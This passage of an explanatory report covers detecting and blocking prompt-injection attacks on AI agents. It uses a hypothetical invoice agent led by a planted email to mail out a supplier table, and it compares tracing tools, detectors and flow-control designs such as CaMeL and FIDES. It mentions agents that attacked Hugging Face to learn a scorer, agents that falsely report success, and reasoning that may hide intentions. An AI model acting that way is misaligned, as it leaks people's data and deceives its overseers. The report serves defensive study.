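2. Another records the programs, files and network connections that the agent uses. It follows every program that the agent starts, and every program that those start in turn, and it ignores the rest of the machine.
3. A matching engine links each model response to the events that followed it. It looks for events from the agent's own family of programs, within 100 to 500 milliseconds, that contain the same file names, web addresses or commands as the response.
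4. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

AgentSight runs outside the agent's code, so it doesn't depend on a particular framework. In one test, a coding agent was supposed to download and build a program, but a hidden instruction on a web page led it to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the actions as not fitting the task. The test covered a single attack, and the paper doesn't report how many harmless runs the system would have flagged.

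Zheng and colleagues measured the cost with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%. The abstract's figure of "less than 3%" is true of that average but not of two of the three tasks. With only three runs each, ordinary variation in the model's response time might account for some of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that the extra time would rarely justify going without such a record.

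An event that follows a response within half a second may have another cause, especially if several agents share a machine, so the claim that AgentSight can "definitively" establish cause and effect is too strong. An agent that gained full control of the machine could also tamper with the observation points, which the paper calls tamper-proof. For the invoice company, AgentSight would record the supplier rows when the agent passed them to the model, but the company would need the payment system's log to know whether any money moved.

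### How much there is to store

Ten spans per invoice and 200 invoices make 2,000 spans a day, which is very little for a modern logging system. The content takes up far more room, because the runtime sends the whole context to the model at every step. In a normal run, the result of the first tool call is part of the input to the next four model calls, the second result is part of three, the third of two and the fourth of one. A log of every model input would contain ten copies of four results. For n tool calls the number of copies is

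n(n + 1) / 2

so a run with 50 calls would produce 1,275. This is one reason why the Australian Signals Directorate describes agent logs as large and often repetitive.

The problem is worse for the run with the attacked invoice. If the company records everything, the trace contains the 4,000-row supplier table ten times: once as the database's result, once as the argument of the mail call, and eight times in the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who later broke into the log would find the data that the attacker stole.

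Storing each piece of content once, and referring to it everywhere else, removes the repetition without losing information. Sampling, which keeps only some of the traces, also saves space and is common when engineers want to measure average speed. It doesn't suit security, because a company that keeps a random one in ten traces has a 90% chance of having no record of a particular attacked run. Even an efficient log contains one copy of the supplier table, and how long the company should keep it is partly a legal question.

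### Showing that nobody changed the log

An intruder who can edit the log can hide an attack by changing one number. A hash chain makes such a change visible. It uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. In practice nobody can find two different inputs that give the same value. If eᵢ is the entry number i in the log, the software calculates and stores

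hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

starting from an agreed value h₀. Each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it, and so on every earlier entry.

The log of the attacked invoice run has five entries, one for each tool call. Entry 2 records that the database returned 4,000 rows. If an intruder changes this to one row, an auditor who recalculates H(h₁, e₂) gets a value that differs from the stored h₂. If the intruder also replaces h₂, h₃ no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old h₂. The intruder has to replace every hash from h₂ to h₅.

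Someone with full control of the log can do that, and the new chain will be consistent. The company therefore needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder cannot write, such as with another organisation. The recalculated h₅ will not match that copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the chain alone would not show because the shortened chain is still valid. If the company makes a copy once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite the entries added since the last copy.

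A hash chain proves only that the entries up to the last copied hash are the same, and in the same order, as when the company copied that hash. It cannot prove that every action produced an entry, that the clock was right, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an agent reports a false tool result and the software logs it, the chain protects the false result as well as it would protect a true one.

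A company can delete content without breaking the hash chain if it stores that content outside the chain. When the freelancer Keller asks the company to delete the note about her illness, removing it from an old entry would break the chain. The entry should therefore contain only a hash of the note combined with a long random number, which the company stores next to the note. When the company deletes both, the chain still matches. Without the random number, someone could easily recover a short text or a bank account number by testing guesses against the hash.

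### What the model's reasoning adds

A model's chain of thought can be the most informative part of a trace, because tool calls show what an agent did but often not why. METR's investigators had to read the agents' chains of thought to conclude that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked. Someone with only the network records could have mistaken the attack for ordinary credential theft.

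In the attacked invoice run, the model might write in its reasoning that the invoice also contains a request for a list of suppliers and that it will send the list. An investigator would then know almost at once which text caused the leak. But the model might just as well write that it is sending a routine confirmation, while the mail server's log shows a message with 4,000 rows. The investigator should rely on the log to establish what left the company. The contradiction is still useful, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour.

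The agent's reasoning is incomplete evidence even when it contains no lies. The model produces it as text, just as it produces an answer, and nothing guarantees that the text includes everything that affected the choice, so reasoning that looks harmless doesn't show that the run was harmless. The guidance adds that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, so an investigator can't assume that mistakes in the reasoning are innocent.

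The company may not be able to read the model's private reasoning. As Wang notes, OpenTelemetry's agent spans do not reveal it, and a company that rents its model can record only what the provider returns. Where the reasoning text is available, it is worth keeping under the same access rules as tool results, since it may repeat bank details from them.

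## How well can misuse be detected from those records?

The trace of the attacked invoice run contains enough information to recognise the theft, but the hypothetical company's agent makes about 6,000 runs a month, far more than its staff will read. Software therefore has to pick out the few that deserve attention. Two figures describe how well such a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacked runs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags. Either figure means little without the other, since a detector that flagged every run would catch every attack.

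### Five ways to examine a run

The attacked run differed from a normal one in that the database returned 4,000 rows instead of one, the agent wrote to a new address, and it made five tool calls instead of four.

**Fixed rules** compare a run with conditions that someone wrote in advance. The company could require that query_suppliers return a single row, or that every email go to the address in the supplier's row. Either rule would catch the attack, and the alarm would show which rule was broken. But someone has to think of each rule first. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraceAegis* that trying to write a complete set takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps. Rules can also raise false alarms when the work changes, for example if the accounts department asks the agent for a full supplier list at the end of the year.

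Software can build a **statistical baseline** by measuring many normal runs, then flag later runs that are far from the usual values. This requires no rules about particular attacks. A result 4,000 times the normal size would stand out, but a new address is weaker evidence because new suppliers have new addresses too.

**A classifier over tool-call content** learns from examples labelled as harmless or as the result of an attack. It could learn that the agent's emails normally contain an invoice number and a date, and flag one full of bank details. How well it works depends on how closely its examples resemble the next attack. An input classifier applies the same technique to text before it enters the context. It might catch the planted request before the agent opened the supplier table, but there is little for it to detect when the attacker plants false facts instead of orders, as Choi and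 colleagues did.

**A dependency graph** records which step supplied the data for which later step. In a normal run, the recipient's address comes from the supplier's row in the table, but in the attacked run it came from the incoming email, and the message came from the whole table. The source of the address is a more specific sign of misuse than a new address, because a new supplier's address would still come from the table. The method fails if the software records the sources wrongly.

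**A second language model** can judge whether a run's actions fit its task, as in AgentSight. It would probably recognise that paying a stationery bill doesn't require mailing out 4,000 bank accounts, even if nobody had written a rule about it. However, the planted text could mislead the judge as well as the agent. Judges are also unreliable on subtler problems. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on *τ²-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, in which judges had to spot runs where the agent had falsely reported success. The experiment tried five judge models and five ways of prompting them, and no combination did much better than chance.

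Many products combine these methods. *ChainWatch* (2026) describes one called MCP-Guard, which passes each tool call through text-matching rules, then a trained classifier, then a language model. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for the Model Context Protocol, lists a scanner that adds a model's judgment to fixed rules. Checking calls one at a time is poorly suited to detecting the invoice attack, because the agent had permission for every call and only the sequence was wrong. According to *ChainWatch*, the published tests of MCP-Guard and two similar systems included no multi-step attacks.

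### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one of the month's 6,000 invoice runs is an attack, and the company's detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs. On average, the detector would raise 0.95 true alarms and about 60 false ones, so only about 1.6% of its alarms would be real.

In general, let π be the share of runs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The probability that an alarm is real is

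P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Attacks are rare, so the false positive rate largely determines the result. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would lift the share of real alarms only from 1.56% to 1.64%. For half of the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, which gives

f = πd / (1 − π) = 0.95 / 5,999 ≈ 0.016%

This is one false alarm a month, and a false positive rate about sixty times lower than the one the company started with.

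A detector whose alarms are 98% false can still be worth having. It reduces the runs that someone has to read from 6,000 a month to 61, or about two a day. A clerk could check two invoices in a few minutes, but may stop looking closely after several months without a real attack. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the number of attacks, which the company doesn't know. If there were ten a month instead of one, about 14% of alarms would be real.

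### What the content of tool calls adds

In May 2026 Zavrak compared several detection methods on the same records of tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol.

The main data came from the RAS-Eval benchmark, which has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Eight models performed the tasks without interference, which produced 605 harmless sessions (a session is one run). Another 3,797 sessions, all using a single model, glm-4-flash, contained an attack. The attacks changed the arguments of tool calls in 7.2% of cases, the results in 11.1%, and both in 81.9%.

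Zavrak described each tool call by its metadata and its content. The metadata consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments, which shows whether two calls had the same arguments but not what they were. For the content, a small language model converted the first 512 characters of the arguments and of the response into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 20%. No task appeared in more than one part, and Zavrak repeated the experiment with three different divisions.

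The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A graph neural network (a model that learns from the calls and the links between them) reached only 0.640 with metadata alone, while the same kind of network reached 0.917 with content. The table compares the latter result with those of other methods that used content.

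| Method | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| Random forest | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| XGBoost | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |

XGBoost and random forest both combine many simple decision trees. They are older than the neural networks they beat and need less computation. The graph added little, but these attacks mostly changed what the calls contained rather than their order, so dependencies between steps could still be useful.

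The results were much worse on ATBench, a second benchmark with 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, most of them only two or three calls long. The best AUROC there was 0.784, from a random forest that detected 61.3% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21.1% of harmless sessions. On a third set, which merged both benchmarks with 832 harmless sessions from another source, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.986. Zavrak warns against drawing strong conclusions from that figure, because the added source contained no attacks and a detector could have learned to recognise the source instead of the attacks.

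Detection also depended on the kind of attack. In one of the three divisions, the graph neural network detected 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 36.8% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing the account number in a payment order is an attack of the second kind. It is hard to detect because the rest of the run looks normal and one account number resembles another.

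A company would also need labelled attacks to train on. Another graph network reached an AUROC of 0.944 when trained with all the labels and 0.800 with a tenth of them. Training it first on unlabelled harmless sessions, which any company has in large numbers, did not reliably improve its results.

If XGBoost's false positive rate carried over to the invoice agent, the company would get about 426 false alarms a month, or 14 a day. At these rates, nearly 99% of alarms are real on RAS-Eval, where 86% of sessions contain an attack. With one attack in 6,000 runs, only 0.2% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

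### Other detectors compared

TraceAegis, which Liu and colleagues built at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls from past runs. It arranges the tools in levels, splits each run into short sequences, and uses a language model to summarise the conditions under which each sequence occurs. It flags a new run if the order of calls is unfamiliar. Otherwise, it checks whether the conditions hold. The invoice agent normally creates a payment before it sends any mail, so the attacked run would fail the order check.

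Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a clinic agent that directs patients to departments and on a procurement agent that submits purchase requests. They used 1,300 harmless runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal runs took steps in an unfamiliar order. The other half followed a familiar order but had content that didn't fit, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat doctor. With the best model for each agent, TraceAegis detected 96.3% of the abnormal runs at the clinic and 93.3% in procurement. The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but its other figures imply about 3% and 6%, respectively.

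TraceAegis's advantage over ordinary language-model judges is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. In procurement, the model GPT-OSS-120B on its own found 49% of the abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. With TraceAegis, the same model found 93.3% and wrongly flagged 6%. At the invoice company, that would mean 360 false alarms a month instead of 140. The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting when a missed attack means losing a whole supplier table, but the paper's main score, which comes from a test with as many abnormal runs as harmless ones, does not show this increase.

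Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis during a security exercise on a technology company's own agent. It caught 132 of 140 runs in which testers disturbed the sequence of steps. This is good evidence that the method works outside its benchmark, but it does not measure how often the method would interrupt ordinary work.

MindGuard looks inside the model. When a language model writes a tool call, it computes attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each part of its context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, turn these weights into a graph and use it to detect poisoned tool descriptions. For every tool that the model did not call, MindGuard calculates

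influence of that tool's description / (influence of the user's request + influence of the called tool's description)

A high value means that a tool not used in the action still influenced it, and MindGuard flags the call if the value exceeds a chosen threshold. For the model Qwen3-8b, a threshold of 0.3 caught every poisoned call but wrongly flagged 38.9% of normal calls. A threshold of 0.9 caught 91.2% of poisoned calls and wrongly flagged 0.9% of normal ones.

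Those normal calls came from a difficult test, in which a poisoned description was present but had not affected the model. In an easier test of 479 calls with no poisoned description, the strict threshold produced no false alarms. The paper's headline figure of 94% to 99% average precision, a measure that covers all thresholds, also comes from the easier test. On the difficult test, average precision was 82% to 98%.

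MindGuard would probably miss the attacked invoice, because its formula uses the descriptions of unused tools and the planted request arrived in the result of read_mail. The graph includes earlier results, though, so an engineer could add a check on where the recipient's address came from. The company would also have to run the model itself or persuade the model's provider to run MindGuard, because customers who rent a model don't normally see its attention weights.

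*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed for groups of agents and represents agents and tools as points in a graph, with their messages and calls as links. A supervising language model examines individual points, links and whole paths, which could reveal a problem that no single agent's record shows, and it can step in while the agents are working. The evidence is two case studies, on an email assistant and on Microsoft's Magentic-One system, which cannot establish a detection rate or a false positive rate.

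#### Two detectors that read OpenTelemetry traces

Zavrak mentions a detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless runs, a figure from Del Rosario (2026), *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*. The test had only 15 harmless traces, of which the detector called ten "malicious", so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 85%. The figure also understates the problem, because the detector called the other five "suspicious" and so cleared none. Among 15 attacked traces, it called nine "malicious" and six "suspicious". The detector therefore gave no useful information, since it called harmless traces "malicious" slightly more often than attacked ones.

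This detector is a language model with eight billion parameters, although Zavrak lists it as a decision-tree method. Del Rosario trained it further on about 81,000 examples and estimates that 90% of them concerned attacks. He concludes that the model learned to treat almost any sequence of steps as a threat. It classified one harmless run, which queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, as data theft. The results did not change with a longer prompt that described most business activity as harmless and included almost exactly that run as an example. The model had answered 74% of questions correctly in a multiple-choice test on security, so security knowledge evidently did not help it recognise attacks.

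Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, had far better results with OpenTelemetry traces, but they were detecting malfunctions rather than misuse. They define malfunctions as errors, repeated calls and departures from the expected path. They reduced each trace to 16 features, such as the number of steps, the time taken and the number of tokens. On a stock-market assistant, XGBoost was right 98% of the time and a method that learned only from normal runs 96%. The second result is encouraging for companies without labelled attacks.

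The task was easier than it appears from these figures. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run abnormal if it called any tool twice, and the features included the number of tool calls, so the detectors could partly learn the labelling rule. Under that rule, the attacked invoice run would be abnormal because it called send_mail twice, but so would a harmless run in which the agent emailed a supplier and then sent a correction.

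The table applies each false positive rate to the 5,999 harmless invoice runs. The tests differed too much to rank the systems, but the last column shows roughly how much work each rate would create.

| Detector | What it detected in its test | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, XGBoost on RAS-Eval | Altered arguments and results | 92.7% | 7.1% | 426 |
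| TraceAegis, clinic | Wrong order or content | 96.3% | About 3% | About 200 |
| TraceAegis, procurement | Wrong order or content | 93.3% | About 6% | About 360 |
| MindGuard, Qwen3-8b, difficult test | Poisoned tool descriptions | 91.2% | 0.9% | 54 |
| Del Rosario | Attacks on groups of agents | 60% | 66.7% | About 4,000 |
| Pathak and colleagues, XGBoost, stock-market assistant | Malfunctions | 97.0% | About 0.4% | About 22 |

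None of these detectors comes close to the 0.016% that would make half of the company's alarms real.

### Why test scores are too high

Real attacks on agents are scarce, and the companies that suffer them rarely publish the traces, so researchers generate their own traces to test detectors. A thousand attacks produced from ten templates will share phrases, file names and sequences of steps. When the same templates appear in both the training and test data, a detector can score well just by recognising them. Del Rosario, who had a language model generate 35,000 traces from templates, lists this among the weaknesses of his data.

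Harmless and attacked sessions can also differ in ways that are unrelated to the attack. All the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from glm-4-flash, while the harmless ones came from eight models. A detector might therefore learn glm-4-flash's writing style. Zavrak checked that the metadata did not reveal the model, but could not rule out that the content did.

Random splits cause a similar problem. Researchers often shuffle all their runs before setting some aside for testing, so runs of the same task end up in both the training and test sets. The detector can then memorise what attacked runs of that task look like. Zavrak measured this effect by evaluating a graph neural network on both kinds of split.

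| Features | AUROC with separate tasks | AUROC with a random split |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

Someone who used only the random split would have concluded that metadata works almost as well as content. The invoice company could make the same mistake if it trained and tested a detector on simulated attacks involving twenty suppliers and let every supplier appear in both the training and test data. It should reserve some suppliers for the test data.

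Most tests are also too small to measure the false positive rates that matter. The test portion of RAS-Eval contains at most 128 harmless sessions, so one false alarm changes the measured rate by almost a percentage point. MindGuard raised no false alarms on 479 clean calls, but its true rate could still be 0.6%, which would mean 36 false alarms a month at the invoice company. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.016%, a tester would need about 19,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. The invoice agent produces that many in a little over three months, so the company could do this test on its own records more easily than a researcher could.

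Detectors tested on a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Wang and colleagues argue that adapting to MindGuard would be difficult, but they did not test this claim.

### Should a detector read the content?

Zavrak's results strongly support letting detectors read arguments and responses. Doing so raised AUROC from 0.640 to 0.917, and the metadata result also varied a lot between the three splits of the data. But the attacks in RAS-Eval mostly replaced one piece of text with another, which leaves metadata almost unchanged, so detectors that read content were bound to do better on this benchmark.

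The attacked invoice differs in its metadata, which shows an extra mail call and an enormous database response. A detector that read only the first 512 characters of that response would find a few ordinary supplier rows. Counting calls and measuring response sizes is therefore likely to detect bulk theft better than reading the content. Reading is likely to work better for a payment to the wrong account, because the number of calls and the size of the responses are the same as in a normal run.

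Reading content creates a risk even if the detector works perfectly, because the detector needs access to every supplier's bank details and becomes another place they could leak from. Storing only the lists of numbers would not remove this risk. Zavrak concedes that metadata may be the only option if privacy rules prevent the inspection of content.

The company can avoid much of this conflict by having a small program compare the values and pass only the results to the detector. For each run, the program would report how many rows the database returned and whether the recipient's address and the payment account each match the supplier's row. These results would reveal both the stolen table and a changed account without exposing names or account numbers. This works because the invoice agent does the same job every time. For a general assistant that writes emails on any subject, nobody could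 list the right comparisons in advance, and a detector would have to read far more of the text.

### An alert afterwards or a pause during the run

Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended, so in the attacked run the supplier table would already have left the company. A late alert can still start an investigation and prevent a second theft. Waiting also lets the detector analyze the complete run.

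To prevent the first theft, a check has to finish after the model chooses the third tool call and before the runtime carries it out. By then the trace already contains the 4,000-row response, the outside address and the message. Fixed rules can compare these almost instantly. MindGuard adds less than a second. Del Rosario proposes under half a second for checking live traces and 5 to 30 seconds for analysing stored ones, but these are design targets that he did not measure. Speed matters when a person is waiting for an answer, but an invoice due at the end of the month can wait 30 seconds for a language model to read the trace.

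False alarms do more harm when they pause the run. At a 1% false positive rate, the agent would stop about 60 harmless runs a month, and a supplier whose invoice arrived on a Friday evening might wait until Monday. The company could reduce this harm with a quick check that pauses the run and a slower one that determines whether to call a person. For half of the remaining alarms to be real, the second check would have to dismiss all but one of the false alarms without dismissing the attack. Two checks that rely on the same sign, such as a new address, would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use different evidence, such as where the address came from.

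Someone also has to be available and have the authority to stop the agent. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July 2026, staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the test runs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes measuring "Time-to-Contain" from agent traces alongside the rate of unsafe actions. The invoice agent has to be contained in less time than the gap between two tool calls, which no person can do unless the software has already paused the run.

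## How can a harmful data flow be blocked before it happens?

Software can stop a tool call using only a rule about what the agent may read, what it may send and to whom, without assessing whether the run looks suspicious. At the hypothetical company, such a rule could stop the attacked invoice run either when the agent requests all 4,000 supplier rows from the database or when it tries to mail them to an outside address.

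### Access limits

A task-scoped permission applies the principle of least privilege to one job. When an invoice arrives, the agent runtime could let the agent read only the row matching the supplier number on the invoice, and only during that run. In the attack, the agent queries the table without a supplier number, so the database would reject the query. The attacker could still steal one row by putting another firm's supplier number on the invoice and asking the agent to mail back the record, but the permission would cut the loss from 4,000 bank accounts to one per email.

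Short-lived credentials would not have helped, because the theft takes seconds and the agent uses its own valid credential. Expiry protects against someone who steals a credential and uses it later, so it could have helped at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents found working tokens in a public dataset.

Authorisation at every call means that software outside the model checks each request and its arguments just before the tool runs. How much this prevents depends on the rule. If the rule simply allows the agent to send email, the theft goes ahead. If it allows the agent to write only to the address on file for the supplier it is paying, the software blocks the email. But an attacker who is a registered supplier could still receive the whole table, because this rule restricts the recipient but not the content.

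### What operating systems can and cannot lend

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent's runtime to the kernel of an operating system and argue that operating systems solved many of these problems long ago. Some techniques transfer easily to agents, such as sandboxing, which runs a program in a closed-off part of the machine, and network filtering, which restricts the addresses a program can reach.

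Other techniques, such as memory isolation, need adapting for agents. An operating system gives each program its own memory, but an agent's tools all put their results into one context, so one tool's output can influence the next call. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs.

A computer can mark part of its memory as data, and the processor will then not run anything stored there as code. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so Pirch and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to label untrusted data and check the tool calls.

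They also tested 16 attacks on four open-source agents running on Qwen3.5-122b, mostly with the recommended settings, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. OpenClaw failed against all 16, NemoClaw against 11, and IronClaw and Nanobot against seven each, although some attacks did not apply to IronClaw or Nanobot. All four agents gave one user's data to another and sent unauthorised messages to outsiders. When the researchers switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5 without adapting the attacks, five of the 16 still worked, so a better model helped but did not replace the missing controls.

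Sandboxing would do little for the invoice agent, because the agent works entirely through outside services that it has permission to use. Filtering by address runs into the difficulty with registered suppliers. A complete rule must consider a message's contents together with its destination.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every step and blocks flows that the policy forbids. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and shows whether an outsider could have written the data. The confidentiality label is L (low, or public) or H (high, or secret).

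When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. The symbol for this operation, called a join, is ⊔:

T ⊔ U = U  L ⊔ H = H

A language model's output may depend on any part of its context, so by default the output gets the join of the labels on everything in that context.

The software checks these labels before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the check as follows. Let ℓ be the label on the decision to call the tool, and ℓᵢ the label on argument i. The policy sets a limit π for the decision and a limit πᵢ for each argument. The call goes ahead only if

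ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument

where ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Two policies cover most cases. A "trusted action" policy permits a call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. A "permitted flow" policy lets data leave only if every recipient has the right to read it.

In the invoice example, the supplier table is confidential and trusted, because the company maintains it and keeps it secret. The invoice is public and untrusted, because an outsider wrote it and already knows what it says. Once both are in the context, anything the model writes gets the combined label:

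(H, T) ⊔ (L, U) = (H, U)

An outside address may receive only data labeled L, so the software refuses to send the table, regardless of how the planted request is worded or how the model assesses it.

#### The cost of one label for everything

The same check also blocks the confirmation to the stationery firm. That email contains only an invoice number, an amount and a date, but the model wrote it after reading the supplier's row, so it also gets the label (H, U). A trusted-action policy on create_payment would block the payment too, since a stranger's text was in the context when the model decided to pay. The attack fails, but the day's other 199 invoices can't be processed either.

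Labels on single values solve most of this. Costa and colleagues describe a finer confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read a value. When software combines two values, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the company and the supplier listed in a row of the table may read that row. The confirmation uses data from the stationery firm's invoice and row, so the firm may read it. The stolen message uses data from 4,000 rows, and only the company may read all of them. Even a registered supplier could not receive the message, though the address rule would have allowed it.

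The company can also set a separate integrity requirement for each argument. An email's recipient and a payment's account must be trusted, while the text of the email may contain details from the invoice. In the attacked run, the recipient's address came from the invoice, so the send_mail call would fail this check as well.

Two difficulties remain. The payment amount always comes from the invoice, so the policy has to accept an untrusted amount, and the labels cannot show that a bill is twice what it should be. The strict joining rule also makes the supplier's row untrusted, because the number used to select it came from a stranger's invoice. The company would have to declare the row trusted anyway, an exception known as endorsement. This is reasonable here because the stranger can only choose among 4,000 records that the company wrote itself. But somebody has to think through each exception,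 because a careless one makes the attack possible again.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the company's standing order to pay incoming invoices, along with the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that reads the mail, looks up the supplier, compares the account numbers, pays and confirms. It has not seen any email.
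2. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one tool call at a time and stores the results in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as the amount due, a second model extracts it. This "quarantined" model has no tools.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks the policy against the origin of the data and who may read it.
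5. If the program stops with an error, the planning model writes a new version.

The planted request reaches only the quarantined model. It could make that model extract a wrong amount, but it cannot add a step that mails out the supplier table, because the program already exists.

This design requires the plan to be right in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's result without having seen one, so testers had to add a description of the result's format to every tool. This is a small task that a company does once. A harder limit is that CaMeL cannot handle requests whose steps depend on the data, such as "do what this email asks".

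Several groups have since tested CaMeL, and their results differ widely in how many tasks the agents completed. *CapLite* (2026), which tested defences on small language models, counted 20 successful attacks against CaMeL in 13,935 attempts. The agents completed roughly 29% of their tasks under attack and used 93,700 tokens per run, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent. *ActGuard* (2026) used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks. It took 212 seconds per task. The undefended agent took 53.5 seconds and completed 35% of the tasks, but 51% of the attacks on it succeeded.

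*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL with GPT-4o needed 2.8 times the usual input tokens and 2.7 times the usual output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's slowness to its many stages, especially rewriting programs after errors and calling the quarantined model.

CaMeL's protection depends on its policy checks as well as the separation of the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the checks switched off, and in one category of tests on the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 injections succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

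### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the one before. It protects the model by hiding risky values from it:

1. Software around each tool labels every field of the result. In an email, the body is untrusted, while a verified sender address might be trusted.
2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
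3. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call.
4. If the model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to, for example, yes or no. A single yes or no has little room for an attacker's instructions, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.
5. The model can also open the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what the agent may do for the rest of the run.
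6. Before every tool call, FIDES checks the labels. If it blocks the call, it tells the model, which can try something else.

Such labels should also limit the damage from false data. If a stranger's email contained a forged message from the finance director, FIDES would label the forgery untrusted because it arrived in the body of that email.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injected tasks, and FIDES with its checks switched off carried out 21. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, but the researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was a real violation. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

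| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, one label for the whole context | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The middle row shows the coarse labelling that stopped the company from paying its bills. FIDES does better in three of the four settings, but its average of 50% is still far below the unprotected agent's 84%. Some of the loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names, which stronger models do less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

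Kolluri and colleagues estimate that each task costs only 1.5 to 3.3 US cents with GPT-4o, depending on the setting. This is 1.6 to 4.3 times the cost of the ordinary agent with labels. At the banking rate of about 1.5 cents per task, processing 200 invoices a day would cost about $3 a day. The cost can be much higher for agents that operate a desktop computer. On 17 such tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports $76.07 for FIDES and $5.40 for CaMeL.

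FIDES controls where data goes, but it does not stop people from drawing conclusions from what the agent does. If the agent sends a confirmation email only when the account number matches the one on file, a stranger could learn whether a guessed number is correct by seeing whether the email arrives. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every outside action after the agent has read anything secret.

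Lahjouji and Colaco advise anyone who can adopt only one advanced privacy mechanism to choose information-flow control. It is the only mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leaks and leaks across a session. Their advice assumes that the labels stay with the data whenever the agent saves it or passes it on. The employee combined the two harmless answers about Keller's fee in her own head, so the company's software would also have to record what each agent had already told her.

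### Agent-Sentry: limits learned from past runs

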